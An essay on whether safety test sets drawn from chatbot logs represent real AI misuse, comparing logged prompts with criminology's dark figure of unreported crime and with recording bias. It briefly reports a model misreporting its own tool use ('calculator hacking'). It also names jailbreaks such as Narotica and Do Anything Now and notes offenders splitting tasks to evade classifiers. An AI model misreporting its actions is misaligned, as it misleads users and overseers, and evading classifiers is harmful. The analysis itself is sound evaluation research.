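# Do safety test sets drawn from observed user prompts represent actual misuse?

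## Safety test sets, observed prompts and misuse

A safety test set is a fixed collection of prompts that evaluators give a language model to measure how often it responds unsafely. Experts write some of these sets. Others consist of harmful-looking prompts picked from logs of what people typed to a chatbot. Misuse occurs when a person uses an AI model to harm others or try to. Log-based sets appeal to evaluators because the prompts come from real users, which should make them closer to misuse than prompts researchers invent.

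Safety test sets drawn from observed user prompts are not statistically representative of misuse. They can't show how common misuse is or which kinds are most common, because the prompts come from the users of one service and were selected according to one team's idea of what counts as harmful. They do carry some information about how models will fail. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, to forecast how often new models would misbehave in the company's own traffic. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, and they picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Unlike the prompts in a safety test set, those conversations were chosen at random and not filtered for harm.

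How often people misuse models is one question, and how often a model fails when they do is another. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (test sets that the field reuses, with an agreed score, to compare models) and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass/fail rates, which bear only on the model's failures. They propose multiplying the two quantities:

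$$\text{calibrated frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}$$

Prevalence is the share of real queries that fall in a given category. In their worked example, an older Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, failed to refuse 2.2% of test prompts about self-harm and 4.9% of hateful ones, roughly a twofold gap. Hateful queries were also nearly three times as common in WildChat, at 14 per 10,000 against 5. Multiplying failure rate by prevalence gives about 69 failures per million queries for hateful prompts and 11 for self-harm, a sixfold gap. But the prevalence figures describe WildChat's users, so if a category is more or less common among them than among other users, the estimate for that category is off by the same factor.

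### How a log becomes a test set

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) took its prompts from the public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot whose terms let its operators distribute what users typed. The researchers randomly sampled conversations from March 30 to April 12, 2023, kept only each user's opening message, and removed noise, the few non-English prompts and personal details. Four of the researchers labelled a trial batch of 720 prompts by hand and found 7.22% toxic.

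Labelling everything that way would have meant reading thousands of harmless prompts, so the researchers ran the prompts through Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, and marked those with very low scores as non-toxic without reading them. On the trial data, this method missed one toxic prompt in 48. In the first round of the full exercise, it marked 4,668 of 7,599 prompts as non-toxic. The researchers labelled the remaining 2,931 by hand, then another 2,756 to enlarge the test portion, and removed what they could not release. The published set holds 10,166 prompts, 7.10% of them toxic.

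Several test sets use conversations from WildChat, whose participants got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish the transcripts (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, *WildChat*, 2024). Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* (2024) reports results on toxic WildChat prompts, which the model should refuse, and non-toxic ones, which it should answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 96.4% of the toxic prompts, compared with 92.0% for the earlier Claude 3 Opus. Refusing a toxic prompt counts as correct regardless of what the person wanted the answer for.

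Experts who write their own prompts start with a list of harms, or of mistakes they expect a model to make. XSTest, for example, consists of harmless prompts designed to make an over-cautious model refuse. In the same Anthropic table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly refused 1.7% of the XSTest prompts and Claude 3 Haiku refused 33.1%. On the harmless WildChat prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused more often than Haiku, at 11.0% compared with 6.6%. Both tests are meant to measure unnecessary refusal, but which model does better depends on the prompts used.

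The most common categories of harmful material also differ between datasets. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) found that sex crimes and sexual content were most common in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public chat log, while non-violent crimes and hate were most common in WildGuardMix, a partly synthetic dataset. They labelled the two sources by somewhat different procedures, which may explain part of the difference. Neither ranking is evidence about the mix of actual misuse, because the WildGuardMix ranking depends heavily on what the dataset's builders thought to include, and the chat-log ranking on who used a free chatbot.

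### What counts as misuse

Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, define misuse as the deliberate use of generative AI to assist or carry out actions that may cause harm downstream, which is close to the definition given at the start. They exclude accidents and malfunctions. The International AI Safety Report 2026 also separates malicious use from malfunction, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Marchal and colleagues also count attacks on AI systems themselves, whereas the definition given at the start counts such an attack only when the attacker means to hurt someone by it. This difference matters a good deal for chat logs because they contain many attempts to break the chatbot for its own sake.

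Many log-based sets label something other than misuse, usually toxic language. Swearing at a chatbot, for example, counts as toxic but harms nobody. Broader labels also mix misuse with other content. *Jagged Judges* (2026) includes a safety policy derived from the annotation guidelines of WildGuard, a moderation tool. The policy classifies a response as harmful if it contains offensive language or explicit sexual content, or if it helps with fraud. The failures counted under such labels could therefore be mostly rude jokes or mostly phishing emails.

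In practice, most flagged prompts are sexual. Zhao and colleagues report that OpenAI's moderation classifier put 88.51% of the toxic user turns it found in WildChat in the sexual category. A provider may forbid erotic fiction, but a person who asks for some and reads it alone is not misusing the model. Sexual material about a child, or about a real person who never agreed to it, is misuse. The "sexual" category includes all of these cases.

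Some people want to see whether they can make a chatbot misbehave, or provoke a refusal for fun. They often use a jailbreak, a piece of text meant to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Many of the jailbreaks in the WildChat log are exact copies of text that circulates online. Zhao and colleagues traced the seven most prominent, which together occur 9,845 times. Three of them, named Narotica, NsfwGPT and EroticaChan, make up about two-thirds of those occurrences. These three look far more like a search for pornography than preparation for a crime, although their names don't prove what users intended.

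Finally, a model can misbehave without any misuse by the user. Williams and colleagues describe "calculator hacking", in which a model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, though the user had done nothing wrong. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test set devoted to such cases, filtered the opening messages of WildChat conversations for those likely to make a model violate a list of design requirements, aiming for chitchat. Its prompts come from real users, but it measures model misbehaviour rather than misuse.

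### Hard cases

Suppose a novelist asks which poison a 1920s housekeeper could have slipped into the tea without a doctor noticing. A classifier may well flag the prompt because it mentions killing and concealment, and a cautious labeller may agree. The prompt is not misuse, because the novelist intends no harm, but it would be misuse if a poisoner typed the same words. Whether the model should answer is a separate question, and the answer is the same for both users because the model, like the classifier and the labeller, cannot tell them apart.

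A polite request can be part of a fraud. For example, a user might ask for a warm, professional sales letter offering pensioners a bond with a fixed return, when no such bond exists. Nothing in the prompt is toxic and the model's reply is competent marketing copy, so the conversation would pass through ToxicChat's pipeline as a harmless example. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, make the same point about influence operations, where often nobody can judge a single output malicious without knowing how it spreads and whom it affects.

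The definition of misuse depends mostly on intent, which a log seldom records. Marchal and colleagues worked from 191 cases in media reports, which gave them far more context than a bare prompt would, but they still call their reading of motives an educated guess.

Under the definition, a scam attempt counts as misuse even if the model refuses to help, because the user attempted harm. A person who asks about hurting themselves raises a serious safety problem but is not misusing the model, since the harm is not to others. In the self-harm figures above, a model can therefore fail badly without any misuse. The definition is least helpful for what Marchal and colleagues call lower-level forms of misuse, such as political outreach that blurs authenticity and deception without breaking any terms of service. Reasonable people will disagree about whether these uses harm anyone, and any count of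 misuse will depend on the answer.

### What to count

Suppose one person runs a romance scam from three accounts. Over a month, the scammer holds 40 conversations of ten prompts each, and six victims send money. This misuse could correctly be counted as 400 prompts, 40 conversations, three accounts, one operation or six victims. If the provider closes one of the accounts, some of these counts may change while others stay the same.

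Counting users instead of prompts can reverse the ranking of two jailbreaks. In WildChat, the Narotica jailbreak occurs 3,903 times and one named Do Anything Now 2,337 times, but 211 users sent Narotica and 531 sent Do Anything Now. WildChat as a whole has about 2.64 million turns, 1.04 million conversations and 204,736 internet addresses, which stand in for users. At least one of two classifiers flagged 10.46% of the user turns as toxic, but this doesn't show what share of users typed something toxic.

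Most test sets use the prompt as their unit because prompts can be given directly to a model. ToxicChat includes only the first message of each conversation, so it misses requests that turn harmful on the fourth exchange. Larger units, such as the conversation or the user, usually matter more for risk. Goldstein and Sastry compare a single terrorist who once asks a model how to make a chemical weapon with dozens of groups who ask routinely and follow up with questions that suggest action offline. A count of prompts that ignores who sent them cannot distinguish dozens of groups from one person who asks repeatedly.

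### Population, frame and sample

A librarian who wants to know what the people of a town read phones 300 people picked at random from the list of cardholders. The population is everyone in the town, the sampling frame is the list of cardholders, and the sample is the 300 people picked. Residents who buy all their books and have no card can't be picked. Phoning 3,000 cardholders would give a more precise picture of what cardholders read but no new information about other residents.

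To represent actual misuse, a test set would have to reflect all the misuse of language models in some period. ToxicChat draws on what people typed into one demo, Vicuna's, during two weeks of 2023. Lin and colleagues wanted their set to follow the true distribution of toxicity in real conversations, and random sampling achieves that for the Vicuna demo but cannot for ChatGPT. They acknowledge this and note that busier services would better reflect users' demographics and languages, but they had no access to the data.

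A provider's own logs make a much better sampling frame, though they may still not cover all use. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, enterprise accounts, conversations with file attachments, and all use through the API, which lets other companies' software call the model. Drawing more conversations from this frame would therefore not capture a scammer who automates letters through the API.

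In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) gives three separate conditions for generalising from a test to deployment: the sample must be large enough to separate signal from noise, its inputs must represent those the model will receive in deployment, and the model's good behaviour must extend beyond the particular prompts in the set. Adding more prompts from the same log helps only with the first condition.

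### Three jobs for one test set

Evaluators use test sets to estimate how often something occurs, compare models, and find the worst failures, often without saying which purpose they have in mind. Each purpose requires a different kind of sample. Estimating frequency requires prompts in the proportions in which they occur. Comparing models requires giving every model the same prompts, with enough harmful and harmless ones to expose both kinds of error. *Safety-Flag* (2026), which compares models as content moderators, takes 198 to 200 items from each of seven benchmarks, chosen so that about half are harmful. That balance suits a comparison, but it means the sample can't be used to infer how common harmful prompts are.

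Finding the worst failures requires difficult prompts, including ones that rarely occur in ordinary traffic, so the test portion of *WildGuard* (2024) focuses on challenging adversarial prompts. Of the three uses, searching for failures is the least affected by a skewed sample.

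## Unreported crime and the unseen part of AI misuse

A skewed log is most harmful when someone uses it to estimate how common misuse is or which kinds are most common. Criminologists have had the same problem for almost two centuries, because police records leave out crimes the police never heard about, which criminologists call the "dark figure".

### Quetelet's constant ratio

Adolphe Quetelet, a Belgian statistician, noticed in the early nineteenth century that recorded crime barely changed from one year to the next. In a passage reproduced in MacTutor's *Adolphe Quetelet on crime* (2006), he wrote that one could predict how many people would become forgers or poisoners almost as one can predict births and deaths. He also knew that the records were incomplete, so to estimate total crime he assumed that the ratio of recorded to unrecorded crime was constant across all offences. Haverkamp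 (2020) discusses this assumption under the name "constant ratio law".

If the police learn of the same share of every offence, say one in three, then multiplying the record by three gives the total, and the mix of offences in the record matches the mix that people commit. But steady records are not evidence that this assumption holds. Suppose the police record 300 burglaries and 50 rapes every year, having heard of half the burglaries and a tenth of the rapes. The record is steady, but it shows six burglaries for every rape when the town has 600 burglaries and 500 rapes a year.

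In 1967 the sociologists Albert Biderman and Albert Reiss argued that the amount of hidden crime a new source reveals matters less than which crimes it tends to reveal (cited in Bellert, Günster and Kozbur, 2026, *Estimating Dark Figures of Crime*). On this view, a bigger record can be as misleading as a small one.

### What victim surveys found

Victim surveys put the constant ratio to the test. Interviewers ask a sample of residents which crimes they have suffered and whether the police learned of each one. The main American example is the National Crime Victimization Survey, run by the Bureau of Justice Statistics. Tapp and Coen (2025), in *Criminal Victimization, 2024*, give the following shares of crimes reported to the police:

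| Offence | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle theft | 72.4% | 75.0% |
| Robbery | 42.4% | 73.4% |
| Aggravated assault | 57.1% | 69.1% |
| Burglary or trespassing | 42.7% | 40.7% |
| Simple assault | 40.9% | 40.4% |
| Other theft | 24.8% | 25.4% |
| Rape or sexual assault | 46.0% | 23.6% |

In 2024 the police heard about three in four vehicle thefts and one in four rapes and sexual assaults. If the same share of every type of crime were reported, all the figures in a column would be the same.

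Some of the change between the two years is probably noise. The Bureau gave half of its 2024 sample a redesigned questionnaire, so the figures above come from only the other half, and robbery victims seem unlikely to have changed their habits as much as the jump from 42% to 73% suggests. The gap between vehicle theft and other theft, however, is nearly 50 percentage points in both years. The 2024 rates are still the latest, because *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) contains no reporting rates.

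The ratio also varies within a single offence. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics, victims reported 13.5% of rapes and sexual assaults in urban areas between 2020 and 2023, 29.1% in suburbs and 52.4% in rural areas. If an urban and a rural district had equal numbers of assaults, the rural district's police records would therefore show almost four times as many. The ratio also changes over time. ADR UK's *Measuring the dark figure of crime* estimated that the dark figure grew in 180 of 348 local authority districts in England and Wales between 2011 and 2017, but shrank in nine of the ten most populous.

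Surveys miss crimes too, and they miss some kinds more than others. For 2024, the old American questionnaire gives an estimate of 560,890 rapes and sexual assaults, and the new one gives 910,530, while their robbery totals are almost equal. The crime analyst Asher (2026), in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*, observes that the difference was generally greater for crimes that victims tend not to report. Vehicle theft is an exception, because the new questionnaire gives about 40% more thefts even though victims report most of them. Still, Biderman and Reiss would have predicted the overall pattern, in which the better instrument changed the mix of crimes as well as the total.

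### Fraud, the least reported

Among the misuses people worry about with language models, fraud has some of the best data on reporting, and reporting rates are very low. In *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, Anderson (2021) used three surveys sponsored by the US Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, and found that only 4.8% of victims complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a private body that handles complaints about companies. Most of those who complained to anyone went to the seller or manufacturer.

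The average combines very different complaint rates. About 20% of debt-relief fraud victims complained to one of these bodies, compared with fewer than 1% of buyers of fraudulent weight-loss products. Debt-relief victims were therefore at least twenty times as likely to appear in the complaints, and an official who read only those could easily conclude that weight-loss fraud was rare.

Even estimates of the overall reporting rate vary with who is surveyed and which frauds the survey covers. In the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017*, about 14% of financial fraud victims had told the police. In Anderson's data, 1.5% of victims had complained to the police or a local consumer agency. Both figures may be right, because the surveys cover different sets of frauds. But 100 reports would imply about 700 frauds at the first rate and about 6,700 at the second.

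The FTC has the same difficulty measuring fraud losses. Older Americans reported losing nearly $2.4 billion to fraud in 2024, but FTC (2025) estimates that they actually lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, depending on the assumptions about underreporting. For consumers of all ages, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the FTC's testimony to Congress, gives reported losses of over $12 billion and says actual losses may have been $195.9 billion.

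### From act to record

A crime has to pass through several steps before it becomes a statistic, and it can drop out at each of them. An AI prompt goes through a similar series at a provider:

| Step | Stolen bicycle | Prompt asking for help with a scam |
|---|---|---|
| Act | A thief takes the bicycle | A user types the prompt |
| Noticed | The owner finds it gone | A classifier flags the conversation |
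| Reported | The owner tells the police | The flag reaches a reviewer |
| Recorded | An officer files it as theft | The reviewer files it as fraud |

The chance of passing every step is the product of the chances at each step. If owners notice 90% of bicycle thefts and report 40% of those they notice, and officers file 80% of the reports, then about 29% of thefts (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8) enter the record. A low rate at any one step keeps the overall rate low, even if the other rates are high.

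For a test set built from a public log, two of the steps are reversed, because the operator has to release a conversation before researchers can notice anything in it. If a scammer uses a paid account with another company, his conversations won't be in the log. If he uses the public service, the researchers' filter still has to flag what he writes. It would probably miss the polite sales letter for a bond that doesn't exist, but it would catch a message full of slurs and threats.

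### The detection-probability formula

All of these steps can be combined into a single number, the detection probability: the chance that an act of a given kind enters the record. If $N_k$ acts of kind $k$ take place and each has detection probability $p_k$, the expected number in the record is

$$O_k = N_k \times p_k$$

Dividing by the total for all kinds gives the share of the record that each kind takes up:

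$$\text{observed share}_k = \text{true share}_k \times \frac{p_k}{\bar{p}}$$

Here $\bar{p}$ is the fraction of acts across all categories that enter the record. A category's observed share matches its true share only if its detection probability equals this average. All the observed shares are correct only if every category has the same detection probability, which is Quetelet's assumption.

Suppose users of a chatbot commit 1,000 acts of harassment and 4,000 acts of fraud in a month. Harassment is crude and easy to spot, so 20% of it is recorded. Fraud looks like ordinary business writing, so only 2% of it is recorded. The record contains 200 cases of harassment and 80 of fraud. Harassment makes up 71% of the recorded cases but only 20% of the acts committed.

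A larger log would leave the 71% unchanged, and so would doubling both detection probabilities. The distortion depends on the ratio between those probabilities. Harassment is ten times as likely as fraud to be detected here, so a true harassment-to-fraud ratio of 1 to 4 is recorded as 10 to 4.

Trends can mislead in the same way. If the provider improves its fraud classifier and detection rises from 2% to 4%, recorded fraud for the month doubles to 160 cases even though the actual number of frauds hasn't changed.

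The distortion also affects failure rates averaged over the whole test set. A model that complies with 5% of harassment prompts and 30% of fraud prompts would fail about 12% of the time on a test set made from the 280 recorded cases, but 25% of the time over the 5,000 actual events. Reporting the two categories separately removes this error if the recorded frauds are as hard for the model to refuse as the unrecorded ones. They may well not be, because a classifier is likely to catch the blatant frauds, which are probably also easier for a model to refuse.

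The formula leaves out false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, a million harmless conversations add 1,000 false cases to the record, compared with 280 real ones in the example. Unless a reviewer removes the false cases, most of the record will be harmless conversations.

### Working back to the true count

Dividing the recorded count by the detection probability gives an estimate of the true count. Wheeler and Piquero (2024) do this for American police forces in *Using Victimization Reporting Rates to Estimate the Dark Figure of Domestic Violence*. If victims report 40% of assaults and a city records 500, the estimate is 500 / 0.4 = 1,250. Because reporting rates differ between groups of victims, Wheeler and Piquero do the division separately for each group. In their illustration, older victims report 50% of incidents and younger victims report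 40%. If police record 80 incidents with older victims and 20 with younger ones, the estimate is 80 / 0.5 + 20 / 0.4 = 210.

The reporting rates come from the national victim survey. The method works well for aggravated domestic assault, because victims report well over half of it and a modest error in the rate changes the estimate little. When only a small share of acts is detected, the estimate becomes very sensitive to such errors. In the chatbot example, guessing a detection rate of 19% instead of 20% for harassment would give an estimate of 1,053 acts instead of 1,000. Guessing 1% instead of 2% for fraud, also an error of one percentage point, would give an estimate of 8,000 acts instead of 4,000.

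Bellert and colleagues tried to do without a survey, using police records that begin in 2016 to study cyber incidents at companies in two Swiss cantons, St Gallen and Zug. The police recorded incidents at a monthly rate of 0.03% of companies in St Gallen and 0.01% in Zug. Such rates alone are almost no guide to how many companies were attacked. The recorded rate would be 0.03% if criminals hit 0.06% of companies and half of those companies reported it, but also if criminals hit 30% and one in a thousand of them did.

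To separate the chance of an attack from the chance of a report, the researchers looked for factors that change only one of them. Economists call such factors instruments. Factors that might affect only attacks include the Covid lockdown, the release of ChatGPT and whether the company is a retailer. Legal changes might affect only reporting, such as a Swiss rule of September 2023 that requires companies to report certain data breaches. If recorded incidents rise after a change that affects only reporting, the rise helps to estimate how many incidents went unreported before. The researchers wrote one equation for the probability of an attack and another for the probability of a report, multiplied the two probabilities, and searched for the values that made the police records most likely.

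An estimated 9.8% to 17.9% of companies in St Gallen suffered an incident each month, as did 2.4% to 10.8% in Zug. If these estimates are right, the police hear about fewer than one incident in 200.

There are reasons to doubt the exact figures. They depend on the instruments affecting only what they are supposed to affect, which nobody can check directly because nobody observes the unreported attacks. A lockdown, for example, might invite more attacks on staff at home and also make it harder for a company to notice them. The method did work on simulated data, where it estimated a crime rate of 72.7% and the true rate was 72.1%. But about 60% of the simulated subjects had a recorded crime, compared with one company in several thousand in the Swiss records, and the method gets less precise as records become rarer. The researchers also cite a US Department of Justice estimate that victims report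 15% of cyber incidents, many times higher than their own result. The study is decent evidence that the dark figure of corporate cybercrime is very large, but much weaker evidence of its size.

### Where the comparison with crime breaks down

So far the argument has treated a misuse prompt as if it were a stolen bicycle. In several respects it isn't one.

The most obvious difference between unreported crime and unseen AI misuse is that typing a prompt does not itself create a victim. The owner of a stolen bicycle knows that it is gone, but a pensioner who receives a fraudulent letter, possibly weeks after the prompt, cannot tell which model wrote it or whether a model was involved at all. The FBI faced this problem when it first counted AI-enabled fraud separately. According to Live in the Future's *The FBI Counted AI Fraud for the First Time*, the bureau logged 22,000 complaints and $893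 million in losses for 2025, but it counted only cases in which the victim or the person filing the report identified AI as part of the scheme. Someone deceived by a well-written phishing email will most likely report it simply as phishing. If the model refused or the scammer gave up, there may be no victim to ask.

Bellert and colleagues list bribery, money laundering, tax evasion and price-fixing as crimes with no individual victim to report them. These crimes are a better comparison for misuse than burglary is, but they are also the ones for which researchers know least about how many go unrecorded. The paper cites an estimate that American price-fixing cartels have a 13–17% chance of detection in any given year. That estimate comes from cartels that the authorities eventually caught, so it could be far too high for the rest.

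A second difference is who keeps the record. With ordinary crime, legislators define the offence, a victim or bystander reports it and the police record it. Survey interviewers independent of the police can then ask the public about crimes the police missed. An AI provider does nearly all of this itself. It writes the usage policy, holds the conversation, runs the classifier and decides what to count. If the provider rewrites its policy, recorded misuse can change even when users behave the same way, and outsiders may not be able to tell why.

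Police have no record of the burglaries they never heard about, but an AI provider often still has the text of conversations that its classifier did not flag. This makes part of the provider's dark figure much easier to measure, because staff can read a random sample of those conversations. They can also change the classifier for a randomly chosen half of the traffic and compare the results, which gives a much cleaner comparison than a lockdown does. But reading the text will not settle cases like the bond letter, where only the purpose is criminal.

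The third problem is the unit of counting. Victim surveys have a mild version of it, because some people suffer the same crime repeatedly and can't tell the occasions apart. The Bureau of Justice Statistics counts such a series as the number of crimes the victim gives, up to ten, and in 2023 these series made up only 1.5% of victimisations. But crimes spread over many chatbot prompts, like the romance scam described earlier, are likely to be common.

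This undermines the idea that each kind of misuse has one detection probability. If a classifier has a chance $q$ of flagging any one prompt, and the chances are independent, then its chance of catching at least one prompt in an operation of $n$ prompts is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If $q$ is 2% and each prompt's chance of detection is independent, a single request has a 2% chance of entering the record and an operation of 40 prompts has a 55% chance. Long operations would then be heavily over-represented relative to short ones. In practice the chances are not independent. If the first message of a scam looks like ordinary correspondence, the next 39 probably do too, and the chance of detecting the operation might stay close to 2% or even zero. A careful offender can also split a task into pieces so harmless that no classifier would flag any of them. The detection probability for "fraud" therefore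 depends on how many prompts the frauds take and how the offenders write, and both can change from month to month.

### What carries over

None of these rates, including the Swiss figures, can be used to estimate how much AI misuse goes undetected. Anderson's 4.8% describes people who lost money and decided whether to complain, and there is no reason to think a classifier catches fraudulent prompts at a similar rate. Quetelet's constant ratio failed even for the crimes he had in mind.

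The same arithmetic applies to AI misuse, even without a victim or a police force, because it requires only that some acts are recorded and others aren't, and that someone has defined what counts as one act. Anyone who infers the mix of misuse from logged prompts therefore has to give a reason to think that the detection probabilities are about equal. For harassment and fraud, most of the reasons suggest that they are unequal.

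Rough knowledge of the detection probabilities can still be useful. In the chatbot example, suppose the provider doesn't know either probability but is confident that its classifier catches fraud less often than harassment. Fraud makes up 80 of the 280 recorded cases, or 29%. Since fraud is less likely to be detected, its true share must be higher. The provider would then know that the record understates fraud, but couldn't tell that the true share is as high as 80%.

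## How detection and labelling shape the record

Recording bias is the distortion that results when the keeper of a record looks for, recognises and writes down some kinds of act more readily than others. Misuse can come to the record-keeper's notice and still go uncounted, because the record-keeper was looking for something else or had no category that fitted. This differs from non-reporting, where the misuse never comes to the record-keeper's notice. A bicycle theft is unreported if the owner never phones the police, but if the owner phones and the officer decides the bicycle was probably mislaid, the fault lies in the recording.

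### Crimes the police already knew about

Victim surveys can measure how much crime goes unreported, but measuring recording bias requires checking the record-keeper's own files. HMIC, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, did this for all 43 forces in *Crime Recording* (2014). According to its press release, *Victims let down by poor crime-recording*, inspectors examined over 8,000 reports of crime. They estimated that the police were failing to record 19% of the crimes reported to them, or more than 800,000 a year. The unrecorded share was 33% for violence and 26% for sexual offences.

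The victims had reported these crimes, so a survey would count their cases as known to the police. The correction described earlier allows only for crimes that victims never report. For a city that records 500 assaults, it gives an estimate of 1,250. If the police also fail to record 33% of the assaults reported to them, the estimate should be about 1,870.

Police also cancelled crimes they had already recorded. The inspectors reviewed 3,246 cancellations and judged 664 of them wrong, including those of over 200 rapes. Forces cancelled 7.3% of recorded rapes, compared with 3.1% of all recorded crimes. Officers had correctly classified 96% of the records reviewed, so most of the errors in the record came from decisions about whether to count a case at all.

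Records can be badly skewed without deliberate manipulation. The inspectors looked for manipulation and found relatively little. They mainly blamed weak supervision and officers who didn't know the rules. Some forces investigated first and recorded later, so a victim had to convince an officer before the crime was recorded.

The sociologists John Kitsuse and Aaron Cicourel had taken a more radical position in 1963. The course notes *Kitsuse and Cicourel Official Statistics* summarise it as the view that the processes that produce deviant behaviour may differ from those that produce *rates* of deviant behaviour, and that an official rate is evidence about the organisation that compiled it. On this view, the gap between recorded and actual crime isn't the interesting question. That goes too far for anyone who wants to know how much crime there is, and the inspectors did measure part of the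 gap. But the argument does give researchers a reason to check first, when a rate jumps, whether the organisation changed what it was doing.

### How a record steers the next search

The bias gets harder to remove when whoever keeps the record uses it to decide where to look next. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, studied this with drug crime in Oakland, California. They chose drugs because public health surveys estimate drug use without relying on police data, as Lum explains in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. By that estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

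Lum and Isaac then gave the police records to an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime-prediction software to police forces. Each day the algorithm predicts where the most crime will occur, so that officers can patrol those places. The algorithm would have targeted black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

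The algorithm had only copied the bias in the records. The researchers then tested whether it would add to that bias by running a simulation in which police found 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. The extra crimes were added to the records used for the next day's predictions, and the predicted gap between targeted and untargeted places kept widening. A later simulation, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), had a similar result for Baltimore, where 40 simulated officers were less evenly spread after 300 days than on the first day.

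The 20% is an assumption, so the Oakland simulation shows only what would follow if extra patrols found extra crime. That is plausible for drug possession but much less so for burglary, which householders report wherever the police are. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) therefore separates incidents that officers discover on patrol from incidents that the public reports. The bias compounds through discovered incidents, because they can only come from places where the police went.

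PredPol's founders replied with data from Los Angeles. According to The Markup (2021), they found that people of colour made up about the same share of arrests whether the software or human analysts chose the areas. This is some evidence that the software was no worse than the analysts, but it doesn't settle whether the records were skewed, since analysts have often worked from the same kind of records.

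An AI provider relies heavily on incidents its own reviewers discover, because a prompt seldom has a victim who could report it. Suppose a provider's users commit as much fraud as harassment. A review team has 100 hours a month, and each hour turns up five cases of whichever kind the reviewers are looking for. Last year's record was 60% harassment, so the team spends 60 hours on harassment and 40 on fraud. It finds 300 cases of harassment and 200 of fraud, so the new record is also 60% harassment and appears to confirm the old one. The manager can't tell from the new record that the true split is even.

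Suppose the manager moves ten hours each month to whichever kind of misuse produced more cases. After four moves, the whole team is looking for harassment and the record contains no fraud.

Real teams probably drift more slowly. The 400th case of harassment is harder to find than the 40th, so extra hours of searching turn up fewer new cases. Tips also arrive regardless of where the team is looking. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists partners and public sources among the ways its investigators learn of misuse, alongside the company's own detection tools. It also describes how the team uses its findings to improve classifiers, which is sensible practice but means that past findings influence what is detected next.

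### The accounts Anthropic banned

The most detailed provider record of this kind covers cyberattacks. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and found that 560 accounts (67%) had used AI to develop malware.

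The 67% figure for malware applies only to the 832 accounts in the study, not to AI-assisted hackers in general. Anthropic had noticed and banned each one for breaking the cyber-related parts of its policy. The researchers then kept only accounts with enough detail to match to the catalogue, which left out others that Anthropic had investigated and banned. The figure also can't be used to compare malware with fraud or harassment, because an account banned only for those would not be in the study.

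The requirement for detail could matter a good deal. Building malware usually takes many exchanges and leaves code behind, so it is probably easier to document than two questions about a stolen password. As an invented example, suppose Anthropic had banned 2,000 accounts for cyber misuse in all, and 30% of the unmapped ones had developed malware. The share among all 2,000 would then be about 46%. A gap of that size could arise without anyone making a mistake.

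The trend in the data is harder to interpret than the 67%. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score, and the share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, but also point out that more users were asking for help inside networks they had already broken into, rather than for help with preparation. That could be a real change in behaviour or the result of Anthropic getting better at spotting such requests, and it is impossible to tell which from the accounts alone. Next year's figures will be no easier to interpret, because Anthropic is expanding its classifiers to catch the techniques that go with high scores. If the expansion works, the recorded share of high-risk accounts could rise even if attackers don't change their behaviour.

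Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, presents case studies from seven areas, including scams, surveillance and influence operations. One case concerns a Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations, and another concerns a network of fake dating apps. Anthropic warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. They are good evidence that people have attempted such things with Claude, but the number of cases in each area reflects only what Anthropic found worth writing up.

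A lack of recorded cases is also ambiguous. Only one of the misuse cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and it concerned distillation, the use of one model's outputs to train another. Anthropic credits safeguards with making those models much less useful for cyberattacks, which may well explain why there were so few cases, but there would also be few if offenders were better at avoiding detection.

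### When two classifiers disagree

Human investigators see only a small part of a provider's traffic, and a classifier usually selects what they look at, so the choice of classifier changes the record. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbot services had shared through public links, and ran two toxicity detectors on them. Detoxify, an openly available model, flagged 4.1% of users' messages and 1.6% of chatbots' replies, while OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of users' messages and 3.2% of replies. Whether users or chatbots appear more toxic therefore depends on the detector.

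Detoxify handles only some languages, and the researchers left the others out of the Detoxify analysis. This might explain part of the difference between the two totals, but it does not explain the reversal well, since a user and a chatbot normally write in the same language.

The ranking of the services also depends on the detection tool. Claude's users had the highest toxicity rate of the five when measured with Detoxify (5.6%), but the second lowest when measured with OpenAI's tool (2.7%). The Claude sample had only 946 conversations, so some of this difference may be noise.

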